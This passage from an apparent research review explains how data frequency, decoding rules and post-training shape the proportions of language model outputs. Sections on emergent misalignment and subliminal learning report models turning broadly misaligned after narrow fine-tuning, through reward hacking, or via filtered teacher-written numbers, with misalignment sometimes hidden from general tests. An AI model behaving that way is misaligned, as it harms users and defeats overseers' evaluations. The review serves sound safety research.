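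Models can use shared structure for facts too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 24 relations, such as that between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they tested whether a single formula could convert the model's internal representation of the subject, s, into that of the object, o:

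o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and vector b are the same for every pair in the relation. Merullo and colleagues tested a formula by using it to alter the representation of a subject, for example so that the model would name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument instead of the trumpet. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data. It averaged over 90% for relations whose pairs occurred together, on average, at least 1,097 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 1,998 times for OLMo-7B and 4,447 times for OLMo-1B. They tested the OLMo models at several points in training and found that how early a relation reached the threshold made little difference.

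The average covers all the pairs in a relation, so a count of documents about Miles Davis alone would not predict whether the formula works. A model can also answer correctly when the formula fails. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84% of stars, but the formula worked for only 44%, and the stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

### Frequency effects in reasoning

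A model that has learned a general procedure may still apply it less reliably in unusual cases. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tasks that have one right answer, so how often the answer appears in ordinary text should not matter. The accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, still differed greatly between common and rare answers.

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
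|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely sentence) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely sentence) | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. It produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when decoding a shift of 12.

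These errors are what one would expect if the model combined uncertain evidence about the letters with expectations about English. By Bayes' rule,

P(sentence | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | sentence) × P(sentence)

Suppose the evidence from the letters favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as likely in English. The model would then favour the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If it could decode every letter with certainty, how likely each sentence is in English would make no difference.

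Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reduce this effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the basic tasks, but gaps appeared on harder versions. For example, when all the words began with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, though its accuracy was almost identical.

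Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning. But the test didn't compare common answers with rare ones, and accuracy can't reveal a frequency effect when every answer is right. Current reasoning models might still show this effect on tasks hard enough to cause errors.

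In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple measures together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words in real sentences: the word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The sentences were not in the training data, so the models were not reciting them. Even with such a close fit, the measures could fail to predict the few words that decide an answer, such as "fair" or "unfair" in a sentence about the toll.

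### Facts learned in another language

The language of a prompt largely determines the language of the answer, but the facts in the answer may come from text in other languages. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their factual questions in influential documents written in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese. This suggests that counting only documents in the question's language would miss some of the relevant training data.

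How much it misses depends on how well knowledge carries over. Suppose a fact appears in 5 Portuguese documents and 1,000 English ones, and that each English document is worth a fraction τ of a Portuguese one when someone asks in Portuguese. Then

effective exposure = 5 + 1,000τ

If nothing carries over, the model has the equivalent of 5 exposures. With τ at 0.1 it has 105, and with τ at 1 it has 1,005. Because recall depends strongly on exposure, the model could know the fact well at the highest of these values and not at all at the lowest. The fraction presumably varies with the model, the pair of languages and the kind of fact. It can't be assumed to be high, since *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the study of invented facts mentioned earlier, is about cases where the transfer fails.

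### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small dataset. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the case mentioned earlier, in which fine-tuning on insecure code led to harmful behaviour unrelated to coding, such as claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it also occurs with other kinds of data. In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

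A model fine-tuned on insecure code can start making statements about enslaving humans. Counting such statements in the training data would not predict this, and neither would counting the examples of insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers who first reported this effect did not find it when they fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Two datasets with the same share of insecure code can therefore have different effects, depending on why the code appears to have been written.

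The broad change seems to have a simple form inside the model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fine-tuning it and extracted a single direction in its internal activity. Adding that direction to the original model caused up to 50% of its responses to be misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work arguing that training finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. If so, the model becomes generally harmful for much the same reason that a learner might pick up the rule of addition rather than memorise separate sums. A single direction is compatible with the persona account, in which insecure code is evidence about its author, but it could exist without representing a character.

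*Knowingly Wrong* reviews work reporting that misalignment can also emerge from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is scored, and even from rewards with no harmful content. One study it cites found that lowering the share of harmful data by mixing in other data, or adding harmless training afterwards, could hide the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training data.

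### Traits passed on through numbers

Data can also pass on a trait without containing any visible sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which the "teacher", a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every output containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training a "student" model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

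A simplified calculation shows how this could happen if the student starts with the same parameters that the teacher had before it was fine-tuned. Let δ be the small change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's parameters, and J the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the probabilities of different numbers. The teacher's probabilities then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

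Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖²

This is never negative, and it is positive if fine-tuning changed the teacher's number probabilities at all. The student's parameters therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the numbers have no apparent connection to the trait. If δ came from one small training step on insecure code, the student's step would also slightly reduce its loss on insecure code, even though its own training data contains no code.

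Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled numbers rather than exact probabilities, so the calculation shows only that the mechanism is possible. The calculation also depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. In a model that started with different parameters, the same numbers would cause a different change, and there would be no particular reason to expect the teacher's trait.

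The effect of a text may therefore depend on which model wrote it as well as on what it contains. Developers already train models on a lot of model-written text, such as the synthetic maths in Olmo 3's mid-training. Any effect on a large model could be much weaker, though, because developers mix this text with material from many other sources, whereas the student in the experiment learned from one teacher's numbers.

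## How decoding changes the proportions

The fifth assumption was that the software draws outputs at the learned probabilities. A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text, and many common rules favour the likelier tokens because sampling at the learned probabilities tends to produce worse text. A model could therefore learn the 80 to 20 split on the toll perfectly and still answer in different proportions.

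### Rules for picking the next token

Ancestral sampling is the technical name for plain sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time. Temperature sampling covers the range between them. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(z)^(1/τ), summed over all tokens z

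A temperature τ of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and as τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Suppose the answer about the toll depends on a single token, which is "No" with probability 0.8 or "Yes" with probability 0.2.

| Decoding rule | Answers against the toll |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (ancestral sampling) | 80% |
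| Temperature 0.6 | 91% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so an 80 to 20 split, which is 4 to 1, becomes 16 to 1.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) defines it as sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an 80 to 20 split stays the same because it takes both tokens to exceed the threshold. With a 92 to 8 split, "No" exceeds it alone, so the minority view is never sampled.

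None of these rules changes which option is most likely at a single step. So when one token determines the answer, the monotone claim still holds, even though the proportional claim fails.

Averaging over prompts can hide the distortion. Three-quarters of the toll documents are forum posts, mostly opposed, and the rest are news articles, mostly in favour. If an ideal imitator greedily continued a representative mix of openings, it would oppose the toll after every forum opening and support it after every news opening. Overall, 75% of its outputs would oppose the toll, close to the corpus share of 80%, even though each prompt would always get the same stance.

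### When one view has a standard wording

Most answers take many tokens, and sharpening each token's probabilities differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. The second operation would give an answer x the probability

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α, summed over all possible answers x′

with α = 1/τ. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe it as a common misconception that ordinary temperature sampling does this. To weigh a possible first token, whole-answer sharpening raises the probability of each answer that begins with it to the power α and then adds up the results. Ordinary temperature adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α.

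Suppose everyone who supports the toll writes the same sentence, with probability 0.20, while opponents use 20 different sentences, each with probability 0.04. With α = 2, the supporters' sentence gets a weight of 0.20² = 0.04, and the opponents' sentences together get 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. Support rises from 20% to 56% of the answers, and it approaches 100% as α increases.

Ordinary temperature affects the same 21 sentences differently depending on where they diverge. If all the opposing sentences start with "No", the first choice is between "No", with a probability of 0.80, and the supporters' first word, with a probability of 0.20. If each opposing sentence starts with a different word, the supporters' first word competes against 20 words with a probability of 0.04 each.

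| How the opposing sentences begin | Against, temperature 1 | Against, temperature 0.5 | Against, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with "No" | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Each with a different word | 80% | 44% | 0% |

A minority view with one standard wording can therefore appear in outputs more often than a majority view with many wordings, even under ordinary settings. Greedy decoding doesn't solve this, because it compares single tokens rather than whole opinions.

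When decoding rules apply token by token, adding documents that express a view can make the model express that view less often. Suppose a smaller corpus has 300 documents that say "No" to the toll and 250 that say "The toll is fair". Greedy decoding starts with "No", so every answer opposes the toll. Adding 100 documents that say "The toll is unfair" raises opposition from 55% to 62% of the corpus, but it also makes "The" the most common first word, by 350 to 300. After "The toll is", the word "fair" leads "unfair" by 250 to 100, so every answer now supports the toll. At a temperature of 0.5, the same addition lowers opposition in the answers from 59% to 50%, whereas under ancestral sampling opposition would rise in step with the corpus.

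Changing the temperature can't, in general, make token-by-token sharpening equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) gives an example in which token-by-token sampling can't reproduce the sharpened whole-answer probabilities, even with a different temperature at every step. Sampling from those probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du built an approximate method and reported that, without further training, it brought models close to the maths accuracy achieved by training with rewards. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that such methods don't sample these probabilities accurately on a realistic computing budget. Sharpening may still help with a maths problem that has one right answer, but it distorts the proportions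 when opinion is divided.

### How much variety decoding removes

These examples assume a model that has learned the right probabilities. Real models' continuations are less varied than those in their training text, as Wu and Farnia found in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* The size of the gap depends on the decoding rule. Wu and Farnia's main test used three-token openings and two-token continuations.

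| Source of the continuations | Effective number of distinguishable continuations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 339 | |
| OLMo, ancestral sampling | 297 | 12% |
| OLMo, nucleus sampling (threshold 0.9) | 287 | 15% |
| OLMo, greedy decoding | 219 | 35% |

Most openings occur with only one recorded continuation, so counting the alternatives after each opening is impossible. Wu and Farnia instead convert each text into a vector with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together. For any two examples, they multiply the similarity of the openings by the similarity of the continuations. They then calculate an entropy, H, from the eigenvalues of the whole table of similarities, subtract the entropy of the openings alone, and report

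exp[H(openings with continuations) − H(openings)]

The result is 1 if all the continuations are identical, and it grows as they become less alike. It also grows with the number of examples, here 20,000, and depends on the embedding model. Only the differences between the rows therefore matter, and the figure of 339 is not the number of ways to continue a particular opening. The differences between rows persisted with openings of three to five tokens and continuations of two to four. For the newer OLMo-3-7B, the shortfalls were almost the same, at 12%, 16% and 33%.

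Two to four tokens are too few to express an opinion on a toll. Word counts from the OLMo continuations are easier to relate to corpus shares. "UK" made up 8.4% of country mentions in the training continuations and 20.0% under greedy decoding, an amplification ratio of 2.4. "United States" went from 4.3% to 19.8%, a ratio of 4.6. The training continuations named 95 countries and the greedy ones named 82, so most of the change was in the proportions rather than in which countries appeared.

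The 12% shortfall under ancestral sampling is harder to interpret, since that rule should leave the learned probabilities unchanged. One complication is that the real continuation followed from everything earlier in the document, while the model received only the first few tokens of a paragraph. Wu and Farnia took these openings from documents split at blank lines, keeping only paragraphs with at least 500 characters and three sentence endings.

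Missing context alone does not necessarily reduce variety. An ideal imitator would account for all the earlier text that could have led to the fragment, and over thousands of openings its continuations would be as varied as the real ones. But three tokens at the start of the input could also begin a new document, a heading or a short post, so the model may be continuing a mix of texts that differs from the long paragraphs used in the comparison. That would violate the second assumption rather than the fifth.

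Longer openings shrink the gap. With 16-token continuations, OLMo's shortfall under ancestral sampling was 5.1% after openings of 8 tokens, 2.8% after 16 and 1.5% after 32. One would expect this trend if missing context caused part of the shortfall. Wu and Farnia instead argue that a longer opening leaves less room for variation. Giving the model all the text before each paragraph would help to separate the two explanations.

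The software settings might also matter. Wu and Farnia specify ancestral sampling only as nucleus sampling with a threshold of 1. Widely used generation software has long kept only the 50 most likely tokens by default. If that default applied here, the figure of 297 understates the variety in the model's learned probabilities. The much larger drop under greedy decoding is safer evidence, because the model and the openings were the same in every row.

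Raising the temperature can restore variety, but some of the added variety may be text unlike real continuations. Wu and Farnia needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the training text's entropy, and about 7% of the output then fell outside their estimate of the range of real continuations.

### Rare text loses probability to bad text

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is difficult to test whether a model gives rare sentences the right probability. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language instead. They trained a GPT-2 model on web text and treated its output as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested those models on other sentences from the same language.

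The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, especially the rarest ones. They gave too much to ill-formed sentences, which the researchers made by corrupting good ones, rather than to common sentences. More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. For sentences in the training set, one model's estimates became almost exact after about five passes, so the errors concerned rare text that the model had to generalise to.

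Those were small models by current standards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports a related test on base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. It compares the average of −ln p per token on a model's own samples with the average on human text. The two should be equal, but on encyclopedia articles and stories the samples became more random as they grew longer. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the gap between the two averages by only about 11% on these texts, though it halved the gap on code.

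Their explanation is that a model occasionally samples a rare token, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it. The text drifts away from anything the model saw in training, and its predictions get worse. Nucleus sampling and low temperatures prevent this by suppressing unlikely tokens. They also suppress unusual but sensible ones, so the resulting probabilities fit human text less well. An unusual argument for the toll could appear less often than it does in the training data, both because the model underestimates its probability and because the decoding rule suppresses it.

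Cao and colleagues measured the unpredictability of tokens in passages of up to 1,024 tokens and found too much randomness. Wu and Farnia measured the spread of meanings across short continuations and found too little variety. Both could be right, because they measured different things, and the artificial-language experiment shows that a model can underestimate the probability of rare sentences while overestimating that of nonsense. But if Wu and Farnia's software did discard all but 50 tokens, that could account for much of the disagreement.

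### Three shares from one model

Even when the model and its probabilities are fixed, the measured share depends on how a researcher asks the question. Suppose a researcher asks a plain question about the toll, samples 1,000 written answers at a temperature of 1, and finds that 560 oppose it, 140 favour it and 300 take no side. The researcher would report 80% opposition among the answers that take a side.

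Another researcher offers two options, "A. No toll" and "B. Toll", and reads the probabilities of the letters. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.05, and other tokens, such as the "I" of "I think", the remaining 0.50. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses this method and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. Opposition would then be 0.45/0.50 = 90%. A third researcher makes the model choose a letter and decodes greedily, which gives A every time, so opposition is 100%.

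*My Answer is C* (2024) found this mismatch in real models by comparing the most likely first letter with the option chosen in the written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU exam questions. Accuracy was 41.0% for the written answers and 34.9% for the first letters. In one test where the prompt contained the example "Answer: C", C was the most likely first letter about 85% of the time, while the written answers were more evenly spread. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews further evidence that models favor particular letters regardless of content, and that written answers are more consistent when researchers reorder the options.

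Researchers can avoid answer letters by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text, but then different wordings of the same answer split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. Most of the right answer's probability belonged to wordings that weren't among the options.

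Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, so that options aren't scored lower merely because their wording is rare. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%, though accuracy fell on some other tests. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition can't change the winner if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the toll example, the probability outside the options is 0.50 and the gap is 0.40, so competition could change the winner.

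One can also ask the model to state the percentages directly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when models simulated a biased coin, the percentages they stated were much closer to the target than their next-token probabilities were. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds a similar difference for survey questions, where stated percentages resemble the spread of human opinion but the probabilities of the answer letters are concentrated on one or two options. Post-training may cause part of this concentration. Stated percentages don't test the proportional claim, which is about the model's answers, because a model could correctly report that 80% of people oppose the toll and still oppose it in every answer.

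Training can narrow the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts asking for random draws from mathematical distributions. The models then followed other requested distributions more closely, including in ordinary language, but some became worse at arithmetic.

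## How post-training reweights learned behaviour

Developers post-train a model to change what it is likely to write. The sixth assumption, that post-training changes the learned probabilities only for tone and format, therefore can't hold in general. How far the proportions move depends on the method, and for one common training objective the change is known exactly, at least in theory.

### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

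Supervised fine-tuning is next-token training on demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so it still rewards the model for matching the proportions in its training data, which now consists of the demonstrations. Suppose they include 50 questions about local disputes, and 45 of the answers set out both sides without choosing one, while the other 5 take a side. An ideal imitator would then take a side in only 10% of its answers to such questions, regardless of what it had learned about those disputes from web text.

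Preference optimisation starts from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred answer in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected one. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

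P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)])

If answer a has a reward 1.39 higher than answer b, the rater picks it 80% of the time.

For tasks such as maths, a program can replace the rater, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms for this, differ mainly in how they estimate whether an answer did better than expected.

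### How a reward changes the odds

Training for reward alone would destroy the learned proportions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best model under that objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. If p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training and p(y) the probability after it, the aim is to maximise

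J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β D(p‖p₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since D(p‖p₀) is the average of ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] over the model's answers, both terms fit into one sum:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln[ p(y) / (p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

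p\*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β D(p‖p\*)

Training can't change Z, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. The best model's probabilities are therefore the starting probabilities, each multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

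For any two answers, Z cancels, and the odds between them change by a factor of

e^([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

Suppose the starting model opposes the toll by 4 to 1 and the reward favours answers that support it.

| Reward lead of support, divided by β | Answers in favour of the toll |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1.39 | 50% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4.33 | 95% |

With β at 0.1, the result in the last row requires a reward lead of only 0.433. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size corresponds to raters preferring the supporting answer in 61% of comparisons. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the corpus's minority view almost every time.

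If two answers have the same reward, post-training leaves the odds between them unchanged. Suppose a model opposes the toll in 56% of its answers, supports it in 14% and takes no side in 30%. If neutral answers have a reward 3β higher than the others, post-training raises their share to 90% and lowers opposition to 8% and support to 2%. The model now takes a side less often, but 80% of the answers that do take a side still oppose the toll.

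With two options and fixed rewards, the formula multiplies the odds of opposition by a constant. More opposition in the corpus means a higher p₀ for opposition, so it also means a higher probability of opposition after post-training.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum, notes that no answer with a positive starting probability ever falls to zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a positive probability can be negligible: a reward deficit of 20β would cut answers opposing the toll from 80% to fewer than one in 100 million. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum itself is concentrated in common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers.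 With equal rewards, a rare correct answer stays as rare relative to the common correct ones as it was before.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. That would avoid collapse but wouldn't restore the proportions in the corpus, since two equally rewarded views on the toll would each get half of the answers.

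### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real training may not reach. It assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. In practice, all prompts share the same parameters, so rewarding one kind of answer can change answers to many other prompts. The algorithms also learn only from the answers that the model generates during training. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and it can't be rewarded until it appears.

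The starting model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning. If that moved opposition to the toll from 80% to 50%, the reward acts on the 50%. Some developers omit the penalty, which sets β to zero. The formula then no longer applies, and the result depends on how long training runs.

The reward is also not a neutral measure of quality. Korbak and colleagues note that models can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and that many projects recruited raters from only one or two regions. In two of the projects they cite, raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A single reward score averages over such disagreements, and the optimisation then amplifies the average.

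### Convergence on one format

Studying how reinforcement learning changes the proportions a model learned from its corpus requires knowing the model's pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch for *Echo Chamber*. All the main mixtures contained mathematical web pages and mathematical code, plus up to three datasets of questions with worked answers, each in a recognisable format.

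| Dataset | Question–answer pairs | Format of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose |

The models were then trained with PPO on school maths questions from GSM8K, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Although the reward did not depend on format, the models almost always converged on one format and dropped the others, usually within the first pass over the questions. The largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

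The most striking comparison is between two models with 150 million parameters each. Both trained on TinyGSM once, but one trained on OpenMathInstruct1 four times and the other eight times. The shares of examples below are calculated from the sizes of these two datasets and exclude any other training data.

| Passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Its share of the examples | Its share of answers before reinforcement learning | Winning format |
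|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 37% | 62% | TinyGSM |
| Eight | 54% | Similar | OpenMathInstruct1 |

In the four-pass model, TinyGSM made up most of the training examples but accounted for only 28% of the base model's answers, so it had lost its lead before any post-training. After reinforcement learning, it accounted for nearly all of the answers. Counting tokens instead of examples might give a different ratio, and the test questions may have resembled one dataset more than the other.

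Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four passes to eight hardly changed the base model's answers, but it made OpenMathInstruct1 the dominant format after post-training instead of TinyGSM. This fits the claim that more of a format in the data leads to more of it in the outputs. But the size of the change would have been impossible to predict from the base model's outputs, let alone from a count of the training data. OpenMathInstruct1 answers were also less accurate than TinyGSM answers at the start, and the eight-pass model ended up less accurate than the four-pass one.

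Model size also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the four-pass mixture, it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and became more accurate than the small model. On a mixture of all three datasets, the small model converged on TinyGSM and the large one on prose, which had been its rarest format. The large model's most accurate format had been TinyGSM. So neither the most common format nor the most accurate one always becomes dominant, although the most accurate one did in most of the small-model runs.

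These results go well beyond what the KL formula predicts. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty as weak as the default 0.001, the formula predicts that training will practically eliminate wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. For TinyGSM to go from 28%, against 62% for the other format, to 95% of the two combined, a TinyGSM answer to a given question would have to be about 42 times as likely to be right as an answer in the other format. In the eight-pass model, even the predicted direction of change seems to be wrong, because the more accurate format should normally have gained.

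The researchers also tested expert iteration, in which the model writes 64 answers to each question and they fine-tune the original base model on the distinct correct ones. Apart from the removal of duplicates, the first round has roughly the same target as the formula, the base model's own answers without the wrong ones. Three rounds caused only a mild shift towards one format. They also raised accuracy less than PPO did, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the near-total convergence comes from how PPO and GRPO train the model rather than from the goal itself.

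Practice may explain why similar starting points led to opposite results. The formula treats an answer's reward as fixed, but a format's accuracy can improve during training. As the model writes in a format more often, it becomes more accurate in that format and receives more reward for using it. A small early lead could therefore determine the outcome. Zhao and colleagues did not isolate this effect.

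With a stronger penalty of 0.01, the small model trained on all three datasets still preferred TinyGSM but kept some answers in prose. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as setting it to 0.001. GRPO converged on TinyGSM even with the stronger penalty. After PPO on the three-dataset mixture, convergence also slightly reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 64 tries, even though single-attempt accuracy rose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off as common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

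### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The models in *Echo Chamber* were small and could choose among only a few formats. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. The researchers measured diversity collapse, the narrowing of a model's range of outputs during post-training, by generating 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and using an embedding model to calculate the average distance in meaning between them. The table shows the diversity remaining after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

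| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | 93% |

The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. DPO then removed much of the variety Instruct had regained, but it had little effect on Think, which had already lost most of its variety.

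Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when the collapse happens, though both versions ended up at a similar level. The order of training also differed between them, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data. Making the Think models answer without reasoning lowered their accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore variety, so the reasoning format didn't cause the collapse.

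Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of its diversity, even though Olmo 3's version of it has no KL penalty. The apparent conflict with *Echo Chamber* may arise because a model can settle on one format while the content of its answers stays varied, and because many of the 15 tasks had little to do with the rewards. The model kept 88% of its diversity when the rewards came from running code and 99% when they came from following formatting instructions. The higher diversity came with lower quality. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, while Think solved 93%.

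The answers mostly became more alike in meaning, not wording. On a story-writing task, the diversity of Think's word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In the same way, 16 answers about the toll could all be worded differently and still make the same argument.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provides further evidence that fine-tuning data can cause this narrowing. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes to write stories, and measured how much features such as location, genre and the main character's name varied. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among instruction-tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, a closer fit to the demonstrations was associated with less variety, and adding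 demonstrations reduced variety further. The likely reason is that a more capable model imitates a narrow dataset more accurately.

One remedy is to label pretraining documents with their topic, genre and other features, so that the model learns to write a label before the text. During fine-tuning, the labels are included but don't count toward the loss, so the model keeps its pretrained range of labels while learning to write better answers for each one. For story writing, this closed roughly 85% of the gap between a fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model.

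### Removing errors or removing alternatives

Users don't miss some of the lost variety, because it consisted of wrong answers. If a base model gets a sum right half the time and otherwise gives many different wrong answers, a better model will be less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. The second figure measures the loss of valid alternatives.

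| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The programming figures depend on the measure of similarity. When the researchers compared the programs' structure rather than their text embeddings, Think's correct solutions looked more alike than the base model's.

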